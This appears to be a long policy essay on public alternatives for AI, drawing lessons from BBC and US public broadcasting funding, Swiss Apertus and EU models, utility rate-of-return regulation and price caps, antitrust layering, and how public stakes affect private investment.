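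Ministers were considering charging people who watch only streaming services such as Netflix, but the US State Department objected that this would discriminate against American companies. An alternative is a levy on every household, perhaps collected with local tax, which would be harder to evade and could charge poorer homes less. The Times reported that ministers might also cut the licence fee by £30, because some feared that a broader charge would look like a poll tax. Raising the same £3.84 billion at £150 a household would require about 25.6 million to pay in full, some 2.3 million more than hold a licence now. Reform UK, a right-wing party, would abolish the fee.

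The BBC wants its charter to have no end date because each expiry, every decade or so, lets the government decide whether the BBC continues to exist, according to Advanced Television's *BBC* (2026). The government replies that regular reviews keep the BBC accountable, though it concedes that the Bank of England operates under a permanent charter. A charter with no end date could satisfy both sides if it required a review every ten years and kept the old terms in force until new ones replaced them. In October, a committee of MPs agreed with the campaigners that political appointments should end, according to the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026).

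### The American buffer and how it failed

Under the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967, Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit that stood between the government and the broadcasters. Congress funded the corporation, which passed most of the money to local stations. The Act barred the corporation from running stations and federal officials from controlling programmes.

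A commission set up by the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, had recommended stronger protection. It wanted a tax on new television sets, paid into a trust fund, and a board on which the president would name only half the members, who would then elect the rest. Congress rejected the tax and let the president name the whole board, subject to the Senate's consent and a limit on how many members could come from one party.

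The corporation therefore depended on ordinary budgets from the start. In 1972 Richard Nixon, who disliked public television's political coverage, vetoed a two-year funding bill. From the mid-1970s Congress approved the money two years ahead, so politicians angry about a current programme could normally cut only later funding.

In April 2025 Donald Trump told three directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting that he had removed them. The corporation sued, arguing that it was not a government agency, and the three kept working. On 1 May he ordered it to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks, which he accused of bias. In July, at his request, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, which needed only a simple majority in each house, according to TheWrap's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Votes to Dissolve After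 Trump Administration Defunding*.

The corporation laid off most of its staff that autumn, and in January 2026 its directors voted to dissolve it rather than keep it open without funding until a more supportive Congress was elected. According to TV Technology's *Board Votes to Dissolve Corporation for Public Broadcasting*, they feared that somebody would use the unfunded body for political ends.

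Much of the US public broadcasting system outlived the Corporation for Public Broadcasting because the system's more than 1,500 stations had local owners and other sources of money. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) describes a year of layoffs and of donations from angry listeners. South Dakota's public broadcaster dismissed the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her programme, then used listeners' money to bring her back as a podcaster. A public AI provider could get some of the same resilience by publishing its models, because a later government could stop funding the service but could not recall the copies.

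### Appointments, money and time

| | BBC | Corporation for Public Broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Ministers choose five of fourteen members, and the board chooses the rest | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who pays | Households, through a fee whose price a minister sets | Congress |
| How long the money is fixed | Six years under the 2022 settlement | Two years ahead |
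| Where the protection gave way | A price freeze during high inflation, and a charter that expires | Congress took back money it had promised |

In both the United States and Britain, losing funding was a greater danger to public broadcasters than direct political interference. Trump's attempt to replace directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting did not stop them working, but the loss of funds closed the corporation within months. British ministers have left the BBC's programmes alone, but its income has fallen in real terms. Designers of a public AI provider who have limited political influence should prioritise the funding rule.

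Funding is safest once the provider holds it. An endowment that paid out 5 per cent a year would need $20 billion to supply $1 billion annually. If Congress gave that sum to a genuinely private trust, a later Congress that tried to take it back would probably face a claim for compensation. The $1.1 billion that Congress rescinded from public broadcasting in 2025 had never left the government's control. A levy on data centres would be easier to pass than an endowment, but Congress could repeal it in a single budget.

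Appointments matter more for AI than these two histories suggest, because Schneier proposes that the government control the design decisions in training and deploying public models, under political oversight. Public broadcasters keep politicians away from that kind of decision. A BBC director-general can refuse a minister who wants an interview dropped, and the head of a public AI provider would need the same right when a minister dislikes how the model describes the government.

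A charter could divide responsibility for the provider. Legislators would decide its purposes in public, such as which languages it must serve, whether it may keep users' conversations and who has priority when capacity runs short. The board and its staff would decide how the model answers. An outside regulator would hear complaints about accuracy and bias, as Ofcom does, but would have no power to approve answers in advance.

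### Where the comparison with broadcasting breaks down

A television programme costs far less than a leading AI model. The BBC spent £263 million, or roughly $350 million, on television news and current affairs in 2025–26. *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a 2023 essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, put the computing for one competitive training run at $100 million or more, and costs have climbed steeply since. The BBC's entire licence income, around $5 billion, is about a ninth of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI was on course to burn in 2026.

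A public AI provider's risk is also more concentrated than a broadcaster's, because a broadcaster can commission hundreds of programmes and survive the bad ones, while a provider that can afford only one large training run a year depends on that run succeeding.

Television programmes keep their value longer than AI models. Children still watch old episodes of Sesame Street, but few people would choose a two-year-old AI model over a new one. An AI provider with a fixed budget therefore falls behind in a way that a broadcaster does not. Suppose a government guarantees $1 billion a year for six years, half of it for training, and the training cost of matching the leaders starts at $500 million and doubles every year. The provider could keep up in the first year, but in the sixth it would need $16 billion for training, more than two and a half times its whole six-year budget. A legislature could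 index the budget to the leaders' spending, but few finance ministries would agree to that. Public money might still sustain a provider that stays a year or two behind the leaders.

Universal service also costs more for AI than for broadcasting. A transmitter costs the same whether a thousand people are watching or a million, but every answer from a model uses chips and electricity. If a public service spent $5 a month on computing for each of 85 million Americans, a quarter of the population, the total would be $5.1 billion a year. The funding that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting lost was about $550 million a year.

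### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Apertus, from Switzerland, is the best-known working example of a publicly built model. Two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They published the training data and methods as well as the model. PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar* reports that the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), 40 per cent of them in languages other than English.

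The model was cheap to train. The project's technical documentation estimates that one clean run of the larger version takes about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. That would cost about $22 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Salaries, data work and failed attempts would add to the total, and the wider Swiss AI Initiative also had a grant of 20 million francs. OpenAI spends $22 million in a little over four hours, though its spending also covers serving hundreds of millions of people.

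According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's older small models, drew about six million a month in early 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Apertus's community lead also knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions.

The most convincing example of Apertus in use is the canton of Ticino, which is moving the automatic translation of its administrative documents to the model. Its migration office handles personal papers in several languages and needs strict data protection, so a well-documented multilingual model suits it. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus for a service that answers residents' questions but had not used it for any client. It found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, gave better answers than the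 earlier version but was still worse than commercial models at keeping to its sources. A specialist at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus for its clients, judged the first version to be about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

Apertus therefore supports half of Schneier's case. It gives a small public things the market had neglected, including support for Romansh, a national language that few models handle well. But it isn't good enough at programming or mathematics to make OpenAI change its prices, and its community lead says the team never designed it to rival ChatGPT.

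The European Union is making a larger attempt with OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions. It has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, only slightly more than the estimate for one Apertus run. Tan and colleagues, who support the project and include one of its participants, say the quality of its models so far is unremarkable next to Qwen or DeepSeek. They partly blame Europe's earlier habit of building separate national models, which split the available computing among so many efforts that none had enough. Two proposals, "Airbus for AI" and "CERN for AI", would have countries pool their money instead.

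### Build, adapt or buy

| | Build a frontier model | Adapt open models | Buy computing or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $45 billion at OpenAI's rate of cash burn | Tens of millions of dollars, plus the cost of running the model | About $5 billion for 85 million users at $5 a month |
| What the public controls | Everything from data to release | The final training, the instructions and the service | The contract, or who gets the chips |
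| Main weakness | One failed run could ruin it | It depends on other developers' releases | It has little say over the model itself |

Building frontier models is the only option that would put strong pressure on private companies across the board. It would also add a competitor to a race that already worries people concerned with safety, although a legislature could order the public provider to wait. Hiring would be hard, because the average Anthropic employee holds tens of millions of dollars in shares. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting and training technical staff inside government so that agencies depend less on contractors. People who care about the mission might accept civil-service pay, but probably not enough of them to match several rich laboratories at once.

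Sanders and Schneier accept in their 2023 essay that public models might be worse and slower to improve, but argue that wider access would still justify them. This is a reasonable defence of public models as a way to widen access, but not as a way to set a standard, because customers can ignore a public model that is much worse.

Adapting an existing open model produces a better product than training a new one, for far less money. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts Apertus and other models to South-East Asian languages, and researchers in Lausanne have built a framework for medical models partly on Apertus. But most of the strongest open models come from companies that publish the finished model without its training data, so outsiders can't check what went into it. These companies also make many of the safety choices before release, and they can stop publishing models. A provider that adapts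 other people's models should therefore keep a small team that could train its own, and store copies of every model it relies on.

Governments can instead pay for computing power and let others decide what to build. In January 2023, an official US task force recommended $2.6 billion for a national research resource. Schneier and Sanders objected that this would mostly help the large technology companies, since it did nothing about public ownership or oversight. Public computing has nonetheless produced widely used models. LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and elsewhere to train models that link language with sound and images, and its sound model had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026. These models are specialised and take far less computing power to train than a leading chatbot.

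Buying access to private models for the public is the quickest route and would probably give people the best answers at launch. Schneier and Sanders reject it because the public could neither see nor control how companies train the models. Their objection is weaker for a translation service than for a tutor in every school. A contract could require fixed prices, a ban on reusing students' conversations and several months' notice before the model changes.

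The sensible plan for most governments would be to adapt the best open model available each year, spend most of the budget on running it, and buy access to private models only for tasks the open model does badly. A country with a neglected language has a good reason to train its own model, as Switzerland did. A large country that wants to keep private companies' prices down has to be ready to spend much more every year, for as long as those companies keep improving their models.

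### Signs of failure

The useful measures of a public AI provider are how many people come back each week and how many public offices would notice if the service stopped. A provider that is struggling to keep users will tend to report downloads, registrations or "people reached" instead. A provider with few users will soon have little money, because taxpayers resent paying for something they don't use. Broadcast television in Britain reached 92 per cent of people each week in 2015 and 54 per cent in 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026), and the argument over the licence fee grew as the audience shrank. The BBC now puts more of its programmes on YouTube, where it loses control over how they appear and loses access to data about its viewers. A public AI provider would have the same problem if people reached its model only through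 Apple's or Google's assistants.

A legislature can strain a public provider's budget without proposing a cut, by replacing a six-year settlement with a one-year extension while it "reviews" the provider, or by adding duties without adding money. The House of Lords committee behind those audience figures warned against unfunded duties and asked that any new BBC duty come with matching funds or an admission that the BBC must do less elsewhere. Short-term funding harms an AI provider quickly. It can't sign a three-year contract for chips on one year's money, so it pays more for short leases, and researchers with other offers start to leave.

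Political control of content is harder to see in a model than in a newsroom, where a journalist can resign and tell people why. An engineer can make millions of answers about a minister slightly more favourable by changing a few lines in the model's standing instructions. The provider should publish those instructions with the date of every change, and log any request from a politician's office. Outsiders can test the model by asking it the same few hundred questions about the government and the opposition each month. If the answers shift shortly after a new chair arrives, and nothing in the published record explains it, the board has probably stopped protecting the staff from political pressure.

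## Imposing public duties on private owners, with utility regulation as the precedent

A public AI provider leaves private companies free to set their own prices and choose their customers, and relies on customers to leave any that treat them badly. Utility regulation instead puts duties on the companies themselves, and a public commission enforces them. American states have regulated private electricity companies this way for more than a century.

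Regulating Anthropic would cost the government far less than buying it, because courts do not usually require compensation for price controls that leave the owners a reasonable return.

### The licence and the duty to serve

An electricity company typically needs a licence, called a franchise, to serve an area and run its wires along the streets. In some states, no other company may compete for the same households. In return, the company must supply everyone in the area who asks and can pay the approved price, and must charge similar customers the same price. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (Lazar, 2016) traces the duty to serve back to Roman and medieval rules that required innkeepers to accept any traveller who was not unruly.

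States accept a single supplier because electricity wires are a natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. Around 1900, competing firms strung duplicate networks of wires across lower Manhattan. The less efficient ones soon went bankrupt or sold out to the company that became Consolidated Edison.

The legal power to control prices is not limited to monopolies. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld limits on what Chicago's grain elevators could charge. It reasoned that owners who put property to a use in which the public has an interest must "submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". In 1934 it let New York fix the price of milk, even though many shops sold it. Congress could therefore probably regulate AI prices, but it is less clear that this would help.

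Private utilities had reasons to want regulation. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the electricity magnate Samuel Insull argued in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted", because he hoped to keep cities from taking over the companies. An AI executive facing a bill to take half the company's shares might support regulation for the same reason.

People often call the arrangement a regulatory compact, as if the state had promised the company a profit. Lazar points out that the Supreme Court has never accepted this idea, and that regulated utilities have gone bankrupt because their approved revenue did not cover their debts.

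### From costs to a price

Most American commissions start from the same formula. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of utility regulators, sets it out. Leaving aside taxes, it is:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs are yearly expenses such as staff, electricity and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. The rate base is the original cost of the equipment in service, minus the depreciation so far. The allowed return is the percentage that the company may earn on the rate base to pay its lenders and shareholders. The company recovers its operating costs but makes no profit on them.

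Suppose an AI company owns $100 billion of new computing equipment, writes it off over five years and spends $15 billion a year running it. The commission allows a return of 10 per cent. The company bills customers by the token, or fragment of text, and sells 15,000 trillion tokens a year.

| Item | Calculation | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | | $15 billion |
| Depreciation | $100 billion ÷ 5 | $20 billion |
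| Return | 10 per cent × $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Allowed revenue | | $45 billion |
| Price | $45 billion ÷ 15,000 trillion tokens | $3 per million tokens |

An essay in American Affairs calls this kind of pricing "one big division problem". The equipment costs the same whether or not anybody uses it, so the price per token falls when use grows and rises when customers leave. If use stays level, the price falls slowly as the equipment ages and the rate base shrinks. In the second year the rate base is $80 billion and the price is $2.87, and by the fifth year the price is $2.47.

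The commission would also have to decide how to treat the cost of training new models. Counting $10 billion of training as an operating cost would add 67 cents to the price for one year. Treating the model as equipment with a two-year life would add about 40 cents in each year, and the company would earn a return on it. Failed training runs are harder to treat, because regulators normally make customers pay only for prudent spending on things that turn out to be useful. A commission that applied this rule strictly would charge every failed experiment to the shareholders, and the company would run fewer experiments.

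### When the cost of a token halves

The formula suits equipment that stays useful for decades. Suppose that after one year, better chips and software let a newcomer supply the same tokens for $1.50 per million, including a 10 per cent return on its own equipment. The regulated company still has $80 billion of equipment to pay off, and somebody has to bear the difference between its regulated price and the newcomer's.

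| What the commission does | Price per million tokens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the formula and keeps newcomers out | $2.87 | Customers, who pay nearly twice what the service now costs to provide |
| Keeps the formula and lets newcomers take half the customers | $4.73 | The customers who stay |
| Cuts the price to $1.50 | $1.50 | Shareholders, and perhaps lenders |

If newcomers take half the customers, the operating costs fall by half but the equipment costs do not. The price rises to $4.73, which drives away more customers and pushes the price up again. If the commission cuts the price to $1.50, the company takes in $22.5 billion. It has $7.5 billion left after operating costs, but depreciation alone is $20 billion.

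American courts would probably let a commission put some of that loss on shareholders. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), Pennsylvania had barred electricity companies from charging customers for nuclear plants they had planned and then cancelled. The Supreme Court upheld this because the companies' overall return was still reasonable. A cut that wiped out most of an AI company's investment would be much harder to defend.

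A commission that expected fast progress could write the equipment off over two years instead of five. The price would then be $5 per million tokens in the first year, so customers would pay most for the equipment at the start, when many were still deciding whether to use the service.

If new software halves the cost of running the company's existing equipment, the company gains instead. Its operating costs fall to $7.5 billion, but the price stays at $3 until the next review. The company then earns $17.5 billion on its $80 billion rate base, a return of nearly 22 per cent.

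### The incentive to overbuild

A company whose profit depends on how much equipment it owns has a reason to own too much. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* that a monopoly with a capped rate of return does not produce at the lowest cost.

If the AI company can raise money at 8 per cent and the commission allows a 10 per cent return, each extra $1 billion of equipment earns its shareholders about $20 million in the first year beyond what the money costs. To serve more customers, the company could buy $10 billion of chips, which would add $3 billion to customers' bills in the first year, or pay engineers $1.5 billion a year to get the same extra capacity out of its existing chips. Customers would do better with the engineers, but the company would earn about $200 million extra on the chips and no profit on the engineers' salaries.

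Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to the telephone and telegraph industry, argued that a company whose return on capital is regulated may expand into other regulated markets at a loss and drive out competitors with lower costs. The equipment it uses there adds to its rate base, the capital on which it is allowed a return, and so lets it earn more overall. A regulated cloud computing company could undercut small competitors in the same way and recover the loss from its other customers.

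For decades the evidence that utilities overbuild was weak. *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) uses a large database of American price reviews to estimate that a utility owns 2 to 4 per cent more equipment for each extra percentage point of return that regulators allow shareholders. An earlier version (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) finds that, over three decades, regulators approved returns 1 to 5 points above what investors would have required under standard financial models. This cost customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion. Most of that came from the high returns themselves rather than from overbuilding.

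Overbuilding would probably cost more in AI, because AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete faster than power lines. Utilities raise about half their money from shareholders. If the invented company did the same, one extra percentage point of return for shareholders would cost customers $0.5 billion a year. If the company then bought 2 to 4 per cent more equipment, as the utilities did, the extra $2 billion to $4 billion of chips would cost customers another $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. AI companies already build far ahead of demand without a regulator encouraging them, but their investors pay for the data centres that stay idle. Under the formula, customers might pay for them instead. A rate base that grows much faster than the number of tokens sold is an early sign of overbuilding.

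### Captured regulators and slow reviews

A commission decides how much profit a utility can make, so the utility has a strong reason to influence it. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, can happen without bribery. Alfred Kahn, who later headed the Civil Aeronautics Board, explained why in *The Economics of Regulation* (1971), quoted by the R Street Institute. A commission is responsible for keeping a service running and depends on the existing companies to provide it, so it gradually comes to treat their interests as the public's.

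The study of price reviews contains some evidence of weak oversight. Regulators often rounded the approved return to a whole number, though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. They tended to approve lower returns after a full hearing than in settled cases. This is only a correlation, since the settled cases may have differed in other ways. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also cite earlier work on commissions' lack of money and financial expertise.

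An AI commission would be even weaker than a utility commission. It would have to judge whether a $10 billion training run was prudent, and most of the people who could tell work for the AI companies and own their shares. It could hire some of them, but many would expect to go back.

Price reviews are also slow. In a formal review, the utility files its costs, the commission's accountants examine them, and all sides call witnesses and cross-examine each other's. The losers can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. Only some states set a deadline. The prices that result may apply for several years. AI models go out of date within months, so a company could easily withdraw a model before the commission had finished setting its price.

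Companies can exploit the delay between reviews. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities waited longer to request a new review when their existing return was favourable. Approved returns therefore rose faster when interest rates went up than they fell when rates went down. The remedy is to let the commission start a review itself, on a fixed timetable or whenever costs change by a set amount.

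### Price caps

A price cap sets a maximum price in advance and lets the company keep whatever it saves. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, it let a basket of the company's prices rise each year by no more than inflation minus 3 percentage points. The company did not have to justify its costs every year, and buying unnecessary equipment only reduced its profit. NARUC describes similar American methods, such as plans that set prices by formula for several years and schemes that share unusually high earnings with customers.

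It is difficult for the regulator to estimate how fast the company can cut its costs, the number it subtracts from inflation to set the price cap. Britain raised that number from 3 to 7.5 percentage points by 1993. In AI, the estimate could be wrong by tens of points.

Suppose the regulator expects rapid progress and subtracts 40 percentage points from inflation of 3 per cent. The cap on the invented company's price then drops by 37 per cent, from $3 to $1.89 per million tokens. If the company's cost per token, including its return, falls to $1.50 per million, it makes an extra $5.9 billion on 15,000 trillion tokens. If the cost falls only to $2.40, it is short by about $7.7 billion, nearly the whole return on its equipment. A regulator could correct the cap using other companies' prices for similar models, but if enough companies sell such models to make the comparison reliable, customers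 hardly need the cap.

A token is also a poor unit to regulate. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does the same work whoever sells it, but one model may use 20,000 tokens on a task that another finishes in 5,000. At $1.50 per million tokens, the task costs 3 cents with the first model and less than 1 cent with the second. A company under a cap on token prices could raise its income by making its model write longer answers, or cut its costs by quietly replacing the model with a smaller one. The regulator would have to cap the price of completed tasks and test the quality of the results every month or so.

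### Private, public and cooperative electricity

The electricity industry also allows a comparison between regulated private companies and publicly owned ones. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), investor-owned utilities serve about 62 per cent of American electricity customers. Most of the rest buy from publicly owned utilities, such as those run by cities, or from customer-owned cooperatives.

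The publicly owned utilities look cheaper. Their trade body, the American Public Power Association, reports that their residential rate is 12 per cent lower on average and that their customers' monthly bills are $27.91 lower. The association calculated these figures from raw averages, without adjusting for differences between the areas the utilities serve. The lower rate cannot explain the whole gap in bills, since 12 per cent comes to $27.91 only on a bill of about $233, and the average American household pays around $140. Some of the publicly owned utilities' customers may also use less power.

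Publicly owned utilities also have advantages unrelated to good management. They can borrow through tax-exempt bonds, they pay no federal income tax, and many get priority access to cheap power from federal dams. But they also have no shareholders, so their customers do not pay the excess returns that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. The American Public Power Association found in federal data for 2013 to 2023 that publicly owned utilities' customers had fewer power cuts and fewer minutes without power than other customers. Boylan (2014), in *Power to the People*, looked at storms. When storm damage equalled 1 per cent of an area's personal income, municipal utilities' residential sales fell by 1.85 per cent, while investor-owned utilities' sales did not fall significantly. The final version of the paper, which uses a random sample of 241 investor-owned,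 96 cooperative and 94 municipal utilities between 1999 and 2012, found that municipal utilities suffered more from storms even though they spent more on maintaining their local networks.

Both results could be right. A city utility may have fewer faults on an ordinary day, while a large private company can bring in repair crews from elsewhere after a hurricane. Boylan measured electricity sales, which fall during power cuts but also when people leave home, so his measure is less direct than the trade body's. But he compared how utilities cope with similar amounts of damage.

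Cooperatives have trouble raising money. Jang's *Ownership Structure and Performances* compared cooperative and investor-owned utilities from 2001 to 2014 and found that the cooperatives paid more to borrow and had little access to money from shareholders. The cooperatives' cost of supplying an extra unit also rose substantially as they grew, while large private companies benefited from their size. A cooperative of universities might share a modest computing centre, but it would struggle to raise $100 billion.

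A World Bank blog post found no consensus on ownership in the international evidence either. The American differences are modest compared with those in AI, where a year's progress can matter far more to customers than a 12 per cent discount.

### The case for treating parts of AI as a utility

The argument for regulating AI as a natural monopoly starts from AI's large fixed costs. Suppose a leading model costs $10 billion a year to train and $2 per million tokens to run. One company serving 15,000 trillion tokens a year would have an average cost of $2.67 per million. If three companies each trained their own model and shared the customers, the average would be $4, because they would spend $20 billion more on training to serve the same demand.

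Competition may be worth the extra money if it speeds up progress. If each year three rivals halve their $4 cost while the monopoly cuts its $2.67 cost by a quarter, both reach $2 after one year, and a year later the rivals are at $1 and the monopoly at $1.50. The economic case for a regulated monopoly therefore depends on progress being slow, or on a monopoly innovating almost as fast as competing companies.

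The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman avoid this problem by dividing the industry into layers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that models change quickly but the structure of the industry beneath them does not.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Duties they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One company makes the most advanced printing machines, one dominates manufacturing, and Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of AI chip sales in about 2023 | Serve customers equally while chips are scarce |
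| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Stay out of the layers above, or serve everyone on equal, published terms, and make switching easier |
| Models | A few companies with very high entry costs | Give developers equal access |
| Applications | Many companies | The rules on the lower layers protect competition here |

They expect the model layer to become concentrated too, because training is expensive and a popular model can learn from its users' behaviour, which improves it and attracts more users. Sitaraman has since partly revised this view. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong model with far fewer resources than its American rivals, he describes the model layer as more competitive than chips or cloud computing.

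Cloud computing is their strongest example, because the main suppliers also own AI models or large stakes in model companies. Suppose a cloud company charges an independent model company $2 for the computing needed to generate a million tokens, and sells its own model's tokens for $2.20 per million. If the independent company has another 50 cents in costs per million tokens, it cannot match that price without losing money, even if its model is better designed.

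American antitrust law offers little help in such a case. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from internet providers, who said that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices and its own retail customers low ones. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market. Antitrust cases also take years, and each covers only one company's conduct.

Equal access would make the cloud company charge its own model team the same $2. But that payment would only move money between the company's own accounts, and it could go on selling its model at a loss. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods they had an interest in, so that they could not favour their own freight over other people's. An inspector can check whether a company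 owns a model business much more easily than whether it favours that business. Separation would be drastic, though, since it would force Google to give up either its cloud business or its models.

They also think waiting is a mistake, because by the time a government fully understands a new industry, the companies may be powerful enough to block any rule. This is a reasonable argument for acting early on cloud computing, where the same three companies have led for years. It is much weaker for AI models, where early rules could protect today's leaders from new competitors like DeepSeek.

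### The case against

In his June 2026 article for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer mainly attacks nationalisation and public shareholdings. He accepts taxes and rules that apply to every industry, but much of his argument also applies to utility regulation.

Thierer's main objection is that licences and price controls turn competitors into protected incumbents. He cites the airline regulator that Kahn helped to abolish, and American communications, where price and entry controls created national and regional monopolies. He adds that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies.

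A licence also gives the government influence over what a company publishes. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. An official who could withdraw an AI company's licence could put similar pressure on the company over how its model answers political questions. This is Thierer's best argument against a general licence for AI models, and neither price caps nor separation would address it.

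Both sides cite the internet as evidence. Thierer credits its success to a policy of letting people experiment without permission. Narechania and Sitaraman credit rules that separated companies carrying internet traffic from companies offering services over it, and required the carriers to treat those services equally. The two accounts are compatible. Anyone could start a website without a licence, partly because these rules stopped telephone companies from shutting it out.

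In the 1990s some states decided that the wires were the only part of the electricity industry that was a natural monopoly, so they kept regulating the wires and let power stations compete. In 1935 Congress had made the mistake of putting trucking, which was never a natural monopoly, under the regulator it had created for the railways, and it did not remove most of the controls until 1980.

A sensible law would therefore put equal-access duties on cloud computing, and on chips while they are scarce, but leave model prices unregulated while several companies compete. It would not require a licence to start a model company, and it should expire after perhaps five years unless Congress renews it. Signs that Thierer's warning is coming true would include established companies asking for higher licensing standards, or the regulator starting to worry about their profits.

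### A duty to serve, and the right to refuse

Congress could not safely apply electric utilities' duty to serve to AI companies. A duty to supply every paying customer would have barred Anthropic from restricting access to its Mythos model, and might have stopped it from refusing the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons. A better rule would let a company refuse particular uses but not particular customers. For example, a company could ban the use of its model for autonomous weapons if it published the ban and applied it equally to the Pentagon and foreign armies. A customer who thought a refusal was a pretext could appeal to the regulator.

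Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues for utility regulation partly on safety grounds, citing models that come close to helping novices make biological weapons. Price regulation would not prevent that. A utility regulator can also set safety standards, as electricity commissions do for power lines, but a separate safety agency could do the same for AI without controlling prices.

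If a government controlled AI prices, its choice of method would affect safety. Under the formula, a company that spends $1 billion a year on safety tests can recover all of it by adding about 7 cents per million tokens to its price. Under a price cap, it could cancel the tests and keep the $1 billion as profit until the next review. A regulator could solve this with what American commissions call a rider, a separate charge that lets a company recover the actual cost of one activity. NARUC warns that riders weaken the incentive to control costs, but for safety tests that drawback is worth accepting. The regulator would still need auditors, because a company could label ordinary research as safety testing and charge it to customers.

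## Checking what the structure does to private investment

Price regulation limits what investors in an AI company can earn, and a public stake limits how much of the earnings they keep, so either can leave a project without funding. The risk is greater in AI than in most industries because a laboratory may have to spend tens of billions of dollars on a model before it knows whether customers will pay for it.

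### The investor's condition

Investors will fund a project when

chance of success × payoff × share kept ≥ money put in + required return

The payoff is what the project is worth if it succeeds. The required return is what investors could expect from equally risky projects elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory needs $100 billion, investors require a 20 per cent return, and failure would leave them with nothing. The left side of the condition then has to reach $120 billion. A 50 per cent chance of $260 billion has an expected value of $130 billion, so the project goes ahead. If a public fund takes part of the company without paying, investors can expect the following.

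| Free public stake | If success pays $260 billion | If success pays $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $130 billion | $300 billion |
| 5 per cent | $123.5 billion | $285 billion |
| 50 per cent | $65 billion | $150 billion |

Both projects would still go ahead with a 5 per cent stake. A 50 per cent stake would stop the smaller one, but the larger one would still return more than the required $120 billion. The smaller project could go ahead with a free stake of up to 7.7 per cent (1 − 120 ÷ 130), and the larger with up to 60 per cent.

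American Action Forum predicts that Bernie Sanders's bill, which would take half of each large AI company, would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. Whether that happens depends mostly on the payoff investors expect, which lawmakers can't observe. But a levy stops investment in the laboratories that were barely worth funding without it, so taking a large stake without payment would tend to spare the market leader and cut off funding for its weaker challengers.

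### Paying for the stake

The condition for private investment does not change if the government pays the same price for its stake as private investors do. If it puts up half of the $100 billion in return for half of the company, private investors contribute $50 billion, need $60 billion back and expect $65 billion. The smaller project goes ahead with a 50 per cent public stake, although it would have been abandoned if the government had taken that stake for free. Some of the largest American public pension plans already invest in AI companies on the same terms as ordinary investors, and Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that they stood to profit from Anthropic's listing.

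The government's stake in Intel is harder to classify because the government paid for it with grants it had already awarded. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, says that the government got its shares for nothing. According to the column, documents unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit show that the deal followed a threat made on Donald Trump's behalf. The shareholders also blame Intel's board for agreeing to the deal before it knew all the terms.

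At the market price that day, the shares were worth about $10.7 billion. If the grants were already Intel's, its shareholders gave up $10.7 billion of stock for money the company was already owed. If the administration could lawfully have withheld the grants, Intel sold its shares at a discount of about a sixth, which is steep but not unusual for a company in trouble. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion in grants or share in the profits from them.

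The larger cost may come in the next grant programme. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory with a $10 billion grant, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the government will later demand shares of equal value. The grant is then worth only $7.5 billion to the company's owners, so the government has to offer a third more to get the same factory.

### One levy, or the first of several

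A tax on past success cannot prevent investments already made. In 1997 Britain charged its privatised utilities a one-off windfall tax of 23 per cent of the difference between their sale price and a value based on their profits in the first few years after privatisation. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. The companies could not reduce the bill by investing less, because it depended on profits they had made years earlier.

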